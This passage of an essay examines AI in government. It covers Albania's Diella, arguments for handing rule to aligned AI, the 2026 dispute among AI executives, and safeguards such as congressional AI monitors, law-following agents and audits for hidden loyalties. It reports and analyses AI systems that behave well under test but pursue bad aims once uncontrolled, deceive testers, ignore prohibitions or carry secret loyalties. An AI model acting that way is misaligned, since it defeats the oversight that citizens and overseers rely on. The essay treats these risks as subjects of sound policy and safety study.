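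Many lawyers would reply that there are always people behind the system, and that talk of machines in power only helps those people avoid responsibility. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about fares, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay about C$800. In Albania, the actor Anila Bisha is also trying to hold people and institutions responsible. She says the government used her face and voice for the AI system Diella without permission, and she is suing the cabinet, AKSHI, a private company and Prime Minister Edi Rama, DW reported. The government denies misusing her likeness.

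Writing about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, Hannah Arendt remarked that a court turns the cogs of a machine back into human beings. But a court needs to find someone who knew what was happening and could have acted differently. If it can't, it may blame whoever was closest to the event. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such people a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who signs 40 decisions a day but has time to check only 12 is in much the same position.

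The person responsible for an AI system needs the authority to change it, and must answer to people who can find out what it did and impose a penalty. On paper, Albania meets the first condition better than most countries, since the decree names the prime minister, Rama, as responsible. But he answers to a parliament in which his Socialists won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025. He has promised each of those 83 members an AI assistant to follow debates and suggest responses, and he calls these assistants Diella's children.

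## Should AI govern where politicians fail

Edi Rama wants AI to keep corrupt officials away from Albania's public contracts, but he still expects to govern the country himself. Other people think politicians govern so badly that AI should govern instead. For years only a few writers took this idea seriously, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began arguing about it in public.

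### The case from human failings

*The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (Bartlett, 2016) starts from the claim that people have a dismal record of governing themselves. Bartlett, a psychologist and philosopher, considers this too obvious to need defending and asks why they are so bad at it.

Part of his answer is that human minds are too limited for the job. Most people can hold only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, while a national leader has to deal with nearly 200 countries, each with its own economy, religions and politics. Every generation also has to relearn the same things from the beginning. The United States requires school bus drivers and airline pilots to pass a test of competence, but not presidents.

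Bartlett also blames human psychology. People protect their own interests, let emotion overrule reason and join political groups partly to feel important. Many enjoy elections as they enjoy sport. He thinks AI would be free of these weaknesses. He argues that people already rely on computers to control advanced aircraft and run stock markets because computers save them from their own mistakes. He regards the self-driving car as a small-scale version of government by AI, since both require people to give up control.

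The argument about memory is weak because governments employ specialists and keep files, so no one person has to know everything. Groups can also judge better than their individual members, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of picking the better of two policies, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 84 percent of the time. In a group of 1,001, it will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

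Real voters follow the same parties and watch the same news, so they often make the same mistakes. If each voter has only a 45 percent chance of being right, a large majority will nearly always be wrong. Bartlett's points about psychology are therefore stronger than his points about memory, because loyalty to a group is a good reason to expect shared mistakes. But if every ministry used copies of one AI model, the copies would share mistakes too.

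Much of the worst government in history came from rulers whom nobody could criticise or remove, so the failures of past governments are a weak argument for appointing an AI as another such ruler. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has struck a working democracy with a relatively free press, because governments that face elections and reporters find it hard to ignore hunger. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people while local officials reported record harvests.

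Bartlett sets aside the question of what good government is, because people will never stop debating it. But that debate is a large part of politics. Suppose an AI system could forecast perfectly that one tax plan would raise average incomes by 3 percent but cut the incomes of the poorest tenth by 1 percent, while another would raise average incomes by 1 percent and the incomes of the poorest tenth by 4 percent. The forecast would be very useful to voters, but they would still have to decide how much the poorest tenth should matter.

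### Scott Alexander's five versions

Bartlett wrote when AI had only recently beaten the best human players at Go. Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read in Silicon Valley, returned to the question in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026, when many people in the industry expected AI to surpass humans at nearly everything soon. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI* that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think AI systems in control might serve those interests best, provided the systems are aligned, meaning that they want what people would want them to want. Alexander finds this view plausible.

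He compares five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalist AI refers to Turkey's Kemalist generals, who left daily politics to civilians but saw themselves as guardians of Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Night Watchman refers to the night-watchman state, which only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

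These models would give AI very different amounts of power. An AI president who served a fixed term, under laws that a human legislature could change, would have no more authority than a human president. An AI guardian on the Turkish pattern would let people govern until it decided they had gone too far. In the version called God, nothing constrains the AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands Alexander to prefer this version. She quotes his suggestion that once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

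Handing government to AI is easiest to defend if the state is mainly a provider of services. Few people care who supplies their tap water, as long as it is clean. If AI could settle benefit claims, run hospitals and catch tax cheats better than people can, keeping human officials would mean paying more for worse service. But unlike a water company, a state has to settle disagreements about which services to provide and who pays for them, and it can use force against people who object.

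The argument is stronger for people who have little self-government to lose. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, estimated that 72 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. A benevolent AI ruler would be much better than many of their governments. But the dictators in charge would choose the AI, and they have no reason to choose one kinder to their subjects than they are.

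### A kind ruler is still a ruler

Like the kind landlord, a benevolent AI could leave people in peace and still dominate them. Liechtenstein's hereditary prince can veto any law. In 2011, before a referendum on decriminalising abortion, Hereditary Prince Alois announced that he would veto the change. Voters narrowly rejected it, so he never had to use his veto. Nobody can know how they would have voted without the announcement. An AI ruler could affect every debate in a country in the same way, even if it never overruled anybody, because people would stop asking for things they expected it to refuse.

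A supporter of handover could reply that a fully aligned AI is incapable of abusing people, which makes it more like a constitution than a master. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did most to develop the modern idea of non-domination, would ask who controls the ruler's power. If engineers decided what the AI can never do, and citizens can't change that decision, citizens depend on the engineers' judgement. In the God version, the AI chooses its own direction, so citizens lose even the protection of the engineers' limits.

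Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to rule by any single power, however kind. He describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wishes that no ruler can satisfy all at once. A permanent settlement would create permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject it. In a democracy, people who lose a vote can try again at the next election, but a ruler that had correctly worked out what was best for everybody would see little reason to hold elections.

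### Could people dismiss it?

A right to dismiss the AI would answer part of this objection. Liechtenstein's citizens have had a similar right over their prince since 2003, when a new constitution let them abolish the monarchy by referendum. In 2012, 76 percent of voters chose to keep the prince's veto over referendum results. The prince is still more powerful than most republicans would accept, but he has that power partly because voters decided not to take it away.

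Liechtenstein could dismiss its prince without closing a school or missing a pension payment, because other people run those services. Dismissing an AI that ran the whole administration would be much harder. Suppose voters value human government at 90 a year and look ten years ahead. Soon after the handover, experienced officials are still available, and voters would lose 50 in total by switching back. They would be better off dismissing the AI if its rule were worth less than 90 − 50/10 = 85 a year. Twenty years later, hardly anyone remembers how to do the work, and the loss from switching back has risen to 400. The threshold has therefore fallen to 90 − 400/10 = 50 a year. Voters still have the legal right to dismiss the AI, but it can serve them far worse than before without losing its position.

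Britain's departure from the European Union is a mild example of the same difficulty. The country had left its trade negotiations to Brussels since 1973, so after the 2016 referendum it had to recruit and train negotiators while they were already at work. Leaving took more than three and a half years. British voters showed that people can still use a right of exit after decades, but Britain had kept its own parliament, courts, tax offices and army throughout.

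Voters would also need to know when the AI was governing badly. If it collected the statistics, advised the newspapers and answered most people's questions about politics, voters would be judging it largely on evidence it had supplied. Somebody would also have to enforce a vote to remove the AI, and in a country with automated police, the only force able to do that might be under the AI's command.

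Even if the right to dismiss the AI worked perfectly, using it would take a majority. If the AI wrongly stopped a man's benefits, he could not dismiss it by himself, and he might belong to a group too small to win any vote. He would need a court that could overrule the AI, with judges who didn't depend on the AI to understand the case. Keeping more human institutions like this makes handover safer, but it also means handing over less power.

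### How would anyone know it was benevolent?

Alexander's proposal applies only if people have established that the AI is aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this. Testing can help with ordinary mistakes, but it must be very extensive. If reviewers check 10,000 decisions at random and find no harmful ones, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A government that makes 5 million decisions a day could still be making up to about 1,500 harmful ones daily.

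People can only run random checks on an AI while they still have the power to correct it, so the checks also can't show what it will do after they lose that power. An AI with bad aims would have good reason to behave well until then. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though less reliably than people could. Models have improved considerably since. Researchers are trying to read a model's aims from its internal workings, which would avoid the problem if it worked, but they can't yet do this reliably enough to justify choosing an AI to govern.

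Nobody can verify that human leaders are benevolent either, and voters have elected many who turned out to be cruel or dishonest. Democracies limit the damage by making leaders easy to remove, so a mistake about someone's character leads to a few years of bad government. Handing government over fully to an AI would give up that protection, and people would have to judge the AI correctly the first time. To justify the handover, they would need much better evidence about the AI than any electorate has ever had about a politician.

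It also matters who has to be satisfied that the AI is aligned. Alexander writes of people determining this "to our own satisfaction," but the engineers who built the AI might be satisfied while most of the public is not. The engineers might also be judging it by their own idea of a good society. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come into the decision.

### Are better results enough?

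If all these practical problems were solved, some philosophers would see no objection to AI rule. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares democracy to a hammer, a tool that people should replace if they find a better one. Brennan's alternative gives more political power to better-informed citizens, but the same reasoning could justify giving that power to AI.

David Estlund's reply to experts who claim a right to rule is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but this doesn't entitle the doctor to lock up the patient's cigarettes. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that political authority has to rest on grounds acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that superior knowledge alone doesn't meet this standard because people disagree about who the experts are, often for the same reasons they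 disagree about politics.

John Stuart Mill worried that even good rulers can harm the people they rule. In 1861 he imagined a perfect despot and described the result as "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought citizens who never make public decisions lose the ability to make them and their interest in doing so. Similarly, Zhou thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves, and that an AI that solved all their problems would prevent this.

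Mill's argument is easier to test than Estlund's, though there is little evidence. Most citizens of democracies already take little part in politics beyond voting, and many don't vote, so AI rule might change their character less than Mill feared. Estlund's argument doesn't depend on how active people are, because someone who never votes can still object to a ruler that takes her vote away.

Neither argument justifies keeping self-government regardless of the results. Few people would choose human government if it led to a famine that AI rule would prevent. But most decisions have much lower stakes, and people often accept somewhat worse results to keep control of their own affairs. Parents raise their own children even when a professional would do it better. A country could reasonably let AI manage flood defences but not decide who may immigrate, even if AI was better than people at both.

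### The dispute of autumn 2026

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, said the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. He urged his listeners to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said his colleagues agreed because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable". He didn't accuse them of wanting this outcome. OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own.

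Teslo's essay appeared a week before the published version of Ball's lecture. Teslo, a scientist and writer, had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One man who was building AI at a large company told her he didn't want this but could see no other possibility once there was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He added that it was much better than what he feared most, that everyone would die.

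Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of people in the AI safety community outside the companies held some version of this view, and a higher share of those in core roles at the companies. The estimate is an impression from conversations, and Parekh notes that it includes people resigned to AI rule as well as people who welcome it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the same figure as the share who support handover, but someone resigned to AI rule might be delighted to see a government prevent it.

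On 25 November the news site Axios reported that the idea was common inside Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions who said some employees had come to believe humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also described an old presentation slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that called Anthropic's vision of a better world a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that Anthropic trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

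Mills had collected several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI once it was much better than they were. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems might lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In an essay that year he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they will make worse decisions.

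Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. A dictator might decide faster than a parliament, but Amodei said that speed would not justify giving up self-determination. This puts him closer to Estlund than to Brennan, because he rejected AI rule even if it worked better.

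He also complained that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The complaint is partly fair, because most of the remarks Mills quoted were about tasks. But in government, completing a task often means governing. An AI that decides a disability claim from beginning to end completes a task and also exercises the state's power over the claimant. Distributing a country's resources is even more political. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

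The argument was partly about business. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" to position themselves commercially and politically while building much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report.

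Critics doubted Amodei's commitment to democracy for different reasons. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that no public ever voted to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and that a democratic process would have begun with that question. Lovely also quotes Amodei saying in February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, but that he wouldn't do this now "because the legislative process is so slow". In September, Amodei told CBS that some form of joint oversight by democratic governments would take years. Yet he had written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027.

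Lovely's point about timing is hard to answer. If such powerful AI may arrive in a year and democratic control will take several, a company will make the important decisions in between. Amodei could fairly reply that Anthropic can't create that control alone, and that he has repeatedly asked governments to regulate the industry.

Williams goes further and doesn't believe the denial at all. He considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of all the leading AI companies, compares Amodei's reply with his other public statements and finds them consistent. He doubts that the old slide, which he dates to 2023, had full corporate approval. The public evidence fits Mowshowitz's reading better. But an executive can sincerely oppose AI rule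 while building systems that would make it hard to avoid, and in that case Amodei's sincerity would matter much less than what his company built.

### Do opponents have an alternative?

Mowshowitz opposes handover himself, but says in *AI #197* (2026) that nearly everyone else who opposes it has no workable plan. He thinks every alternative he has seen would either lead to something worse or soon collapse. Suppose people kept the final say over AI systems that were far cleverer than they were. A country or company that let its AI decide freely would act faster and make better decisions than its rivals, so they would have to do the same. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who observes that organisations, whatever their original goals, end up "giving more of oneself" to AI because those that do so succeed.

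He concludes that every alternative is worse than handover except not building superintelligent AI at all. This follows if the competitive pressure is as strong as he thinks and no agreement can restrain it. His argument is much weaker as a defence of putting today's AI in charge of public administration. Denmark would not risk conquest by letting its officials continue to decide benefit claims. Governments face some pressure to be efficient, but they have long tolerated slow offices.

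In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. A limit on relative capability would rule out the God version of handover, which needs an AI vastly cleverer than everyone else. Mowshowitz praised the post. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. OpenAI's call for "evolving limits" gives this view some support, since a company could ask for the limit to rise whenever its next model was about to reach it.

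Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has a more technical proposal, which is to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of dangerous ones. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak accepts that this requires a cap on the speed of progress and doesn't know a good way to set one. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes giving that decision to ordinary people through a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could give a limit the democratic legitimacy that a company's promise lacks, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions, including governments that had reason to ignore them.

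Parekh expects billions of AI systems to work for billions of people, with no single ruler to hand power to. This would avoid the concentration of power that Zhou objects to, but people could still lose control of the result, just as no one controls a financial panic. Mowshowitz's challenge also applies here, because AI systems that worked together would have an advantage over systems that each waited for their owner's approval.

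### What the public wants

The best-known surveys on replacing politicians with AI are several years old. In January 2019, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in eight European countries about letting AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter were in favour. Two years later the researchers asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an algorithm, and 51 percent of the Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of people in Britain and 60 percent of Americans were against.

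Support may not have doubled in those two years. The later survey covered different countries and asked a different question, which combined two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians could say yes without much liking the algorithm. The later question also left most seats with people, while the earlier one could suggest that AI would run the country.

Dissatisfaction with politicians doesn't seem to make Americans want AI in their place. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, about 60 percent said AI should play no role, not even a small one, in deciding how to govern the country. Later that year, only 17 percent told Pew they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. So at least some people who distrust the government must also want to keep AI out of it.

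Their answers depended heavily on what the AI would do. In the June survey, about 70 percent wanted AI to have at least a small role in searching government benefit claims for fraud. A fraud search normally produces a list of suspicious cases for somebody to examine, so people may have assumed an official would make the decision. They may also have been thinking of other people's claims, and Australians who received Robodebt letters would probably have answered differently.

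Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared advice and decisions more directly in an experiment published in 2020. They divided 572 people into groups that read about European Union policy being made by politicians alone, by politicians together with AI, or by AI alone. People considered the process and its results equally legitimate whether politicians worked with or without AI, but tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They also thought the existing system, in which politicians decide alone, gave citizens the most opportunity to take part.

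AI is far more capable now than when these people answered, and many more of them use it every day, so opinion may have changed. Some evidence suggests that full handover remains unpopular. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) describes a recent poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as AI's well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. The comparison with pets probably made the offer less attractive. More people might have accepted AI making the same decisions if the question had been about shorter waits for hospital treatment.

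Politicians who read such surveys can make AI acceptable by keeping an official in the process and calling the system an adviser. But if the official has no time to read most of what she signs, the AI will be making most of the decisions, even though the public only approved of it giving advice.

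## Laws, technical rules and reforms that could keep power in democratic hands

An official who signs whatever the software prepares is a weak safeguard, so lawyers, engineers and political theorists have looked for stronger ones. Most of their proposals would restore checks that human staff used to provide, such as refusing an order, delaying it or witnessing what was done. Governments have tried very few of these proposals on AI, and the best evidence often comes from similar, older laws.

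### Approval in advance and emergencies that expire

A US agency can usually buy any AI system that fits its budget. If Congress objects, it has to pass a law to stop the agency, and the president can veto that law. Rozenshtein suggests reversing the default, so that the executive branch could not use a high-capability AI system until Congress had authorised it. Deadlock would then leave the agency without the system.

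Arms sales follow the opposite rule. The president tells Congress about a large sale in advance, and the sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 it voted against several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Donald Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

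Congress would be overwhelmed if it had to approve each AI system separately, an option that Lawfare raises. For 2025, agencies reported about three high-impact uses of AI for every law the current Congress has passed. Legislators would have to vote on broad categories, or only on the most dangerous systems, which would give agencies a reason to describe a system as less dangerous than it is. Rozenshtein also expects presidents to interpret such a law narrowly or use official secrecy to conceal systems.

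One proposal would end national emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renewed them. In 2019 a Republican-led Senate committee backed a 30-day limit by 12 votes to 2, but it never became law. Pennsylvania did adopt a limit. In 2020 its legislature voted to end the governor's Covid emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that the governor could veto that vote. Legislators then proposed an amendment to the state constitution, which does not need the governor's signature, and in May 2021 voters limited emergencies to 21 days unless the legislature agrees to extend them. Amending the federal Constitution is harder because it requires two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The last amendment was ratified in 1992.

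An expiry date on emergency powers does little if legislators renew them out of habit or fear. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended the state of emergency six times. When it lapsed two years later, a new law had already made some of its police powers permanent.

Congress would also need someone to find out what the executive's AI was doing. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general with technical staff and access to classified systems. Congress has put inspectors general inside agencies since 1978, but Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he broke the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she did not reinstate them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to give such inspectors much more protection.

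An AI inspector who worked for Congress would be safer than one who answered to the president. The government's main AI testing centre is in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, posed as attackers and got workable plans from four well-known chatbots. But anyone can use those chatbots, and the office would need the Pentagon's cooperation to test a secret military system.

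### A Congress with its own AI

Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that better laws will not be enough, because human legislators could not keep up with an executive run by superintelligent AI. In *Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of the same book, he proposes that Congress should have as much computing power as the executive and equally strong AI models. Its AI would monitor the executive's AI minute by minute, with access to every instruction, answer and step of reasoning. Both branches would vet the monitoring systems for impartiality. If Congress discovered unconstitutional behaviour, it could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing.

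The monitoring is the best part of this plan because it would give an automated government's records to people the president can't fire. AI could also read all of those records, while a human inspector might get through a few hundred.

But someone in Congress has to act on what the AI finds, and a majority from the president's party may not want to. A 1928 law suggests a partial answer. Any seven members of the House oversight committee can use it to request information from the executive, so the minority party doesn't need the chair's permission. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce these requests. Fisher's monitoring system would avoid that problem if it sent its alerts to both parties at the same time.

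The power to cut off payments is harder to arrange. Once Congress has granted money for a year, it normally needs another law to take the money back, which the president can veto. Congress could avoid the veto by funding the executive's AI for only a month at a time, so the money would run out unless both chambers voted for more. That would still be slow by Fisher's standard, since he fears that a month of automated misrule could do as much damage as years of ordinary misrule.

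A legislature's threat to cut off funding for the government's AI would weaken as AI took over essential services. Legislators who cut off the money might also stop pension payments, and voters would blame them. The threat would be weaker still if the government owned its data centres, because it could probably keep the machines running for some time without new money.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

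In her 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Lawfare points out that the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and that fear of prison is a powerful reason to do so. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent, so *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls for building the duty to refuse into the agent's design.

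A law-following AI agent does what its user wants, but only within the law. Before it acts, it looks up the relevant statutes and court decisions and judges whether the action would break them. It can ask a human lawyer when the question is hard. Language models can read laws as they stand, whereas legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. One OpenAI model was earning A-plus grades in law school exams in spring 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

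*Law-Following AI* recommends that AI agents have to pass a test before the government gives them any job in which lawbreaking could seriously threaten life or liberty. Suing after the harm is a poor alternative because government officials and agencies often have immunity. Congress could also require the government's AI agents to run only on chips designed to support certified agents, and courts could strike down regulations written by agents that had not passed.

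The main reasons to have AI agents follow the law, rather than a developer's idea of good behaviour, are that elected legislators made it and courts can settle disputes about what it means. This answers the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic, an unelected company, was setting limits for the armed forces. But no statute specifically prohibited the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, so a law-following agent might have carried out both.

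Legislators wrote most existing laws with human limits in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed and scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a machine.

AI agents that obeyed every law to the letter would bring back the problems of perfect enforcement. Under a rule against vehicles in a park, an agent that read only the words might stop an ambulance, while one that reasoned freely about the rule's purpose might let too much through. Participants at the 2025 workshop recognized that designers would have to choose between these methods of interpretation, which judges have debated for generations, and that agents would then apply that choice on an enormous scale.

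According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), training may not make legal compliance last. Models have sometimes deceived their testers and ignored explicit prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law during an evaluation and break it when nobody was checking. A high score on a legal test would then show that the agent understood the law, but not that it was disposed to follow it.

### Who decides what the law means

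An agent that refuses illegal orders needs a way to decide which orders are illegal, and the president and the courts may disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide than to have it rely on its own reading of the law, which might lead it to act on conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares. In its prediction, the agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since none of these makes an action legal.

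An AI agent working on Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably have refused to send the debt letters if it had judged their legality by predicting court decisions, but would have sent them all if it had accepted the government's official position.

The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, but usually leaves this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002, that office told the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. An AI agent that followed the office's opinions would have accepted waterboarding as lawful.

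Some legal limits on the president, particularly in military matters, almost never come before a judge, so there is little basis for predicting how a court would rule on them. Relying on such predictions would also make judges more powerful. If all government agents changed their behaviour after one ruling, a single district judge with unusual views could redirect the whole administration, and campaigners would seek out such a judge.

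O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to three district judges drawn at random from around the country. If one judge in ten held an eccentric view, the chance that at least two of the three held it would be 2.8 percent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

An executive could also make its AI agents obey rulings too narrowly. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't stop the government from applying a policy to people who have not sued. An agent might restore one woman's visa under a court order but keep cancelling other people's visas on the same grounds.

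It is unsettled whether Congress could force the executive to use AI that rejects the president's reading of the law. Supporters of unitary executive theory would say it could not. Congress would probably have a stronger legal case for refusing to fund agents that lack this safeguard, although *Lawfare*'s scholars also treat the limits of its power over funding as an open question.

### What AI companies tell their models

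AI companies can make their models refuse to help with coups without permission from Congress. Forethought urges them to write rules against such help into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Anthropic has done something close to this. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has always required. It says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

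Under the constitution, Claude should judge legitimacy by how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping with the most extreme attempts at illegitimate control is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument. OpenAI's Model Spec is worded more generally. Its late 2025 version rules out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes.

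These rules have gaps. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models but not every specialised one, and a government might want a specialised one. The constitution also tells Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic reasonably doubts that the model's judgement is good enough, but a model that only refuses to take part does less than a conscientious official, who could also alert outsiders. *Lawfare*'s agenda asks whether government AI could instead alert Congress automatically, through a channel provided by law.

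Power grabs can also be hard for a model to recognise, because much of the work would look like lobbying, drafting or security testing, and a plotter could divide it among hundreds of conversations. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records and review patterns of use, taking each user's job into account. A company can also rewrite its rules. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small team at Anthropic wrote the constitution with advice from the model and a few outside experts, but without the public.

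### Checking for hidden loyalties

Written rules do not protect against a model that secretly serves someone else. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not.

Forethought concludes that auditors need deep access, including to the code that produced the model. It also proposes dividing development among several teams so that no single executive could insert a loyalty unnoticed. The experiment is encouraging, but nobody in it used superior AI to defeat the auditors.

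To protect companies' secrets, Fisher would have AI do the auditing and delete what it learned if it found nothing wrong. The AI auditors would need auditing too. He thinks people must establish trust in the first ones while humans still build them, and then use them to check their successors. AI systems from several companies would check one another in case one line of auditors went wrong.

The protection depends on how different those systems are. If three auditors each miss a hidden loyalty one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot that covers one case in twenty, they will all miss at least those cases, and adding more auditors with the same blind spot won't help. Models that different companies train on much the same data may well share blind spots.

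### Help for legislators

AI can make laws easier to draft, but that may do little to strengthen weak legislatures, because drafting was never the hard part of lawmaking. In Porto Alegre, the councillor behind the AI-written ordinance on water meters gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt, and his colleagues passed the result unanimously. In the US Congress, AI could help members write many more bills without narrowing the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that no bill can get enough support to change.

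AI might help more with understanding what others have written. Schneier on Security cites LLaMandement, an AI model that the French government developed to help parliament consider amendments. French tax officials built it on a Meta model to summarise amendments and speed up their handling. But civil servants use its summaries to prepare briefing notes for ministers, so its main effect may be to help the government answer parliament faster.

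Legislators would gain more from AI that served them directly. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Rozenshtein would bring it back. AI could also compare an agency's spending with the statute that authorised it, or read the thousands of pages a subpoena produces. *Lawfare*'s agenda considers whether AI could find compromises that both parties would accept. That would address deadlock itself, but only where a compromise exists and nobody gains from refusing it.

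Schneier on Security warns that the benefit depends on who controls the tool. If legislative offices use AI mainly to turn their party leaders' wishes into bills, ordinary members will have even less influence. A member with an independent tool could rely less on lobbyists for expertise. Such tools would cost little, and adopting them needs no law because each chamber can change its own budget requests and working methods, and members can choose their own software.

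### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Citizens could also use AI to work out common positions themselves. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower its voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner, which members then criticised and the system revised.

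The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time over one that a human mediator wrote from the same opinions. Agreement among group members also rose by about eight percentage points. The machine's revised statements gave noticeable weight to dissenters' criticisms, not just to the majority's views.

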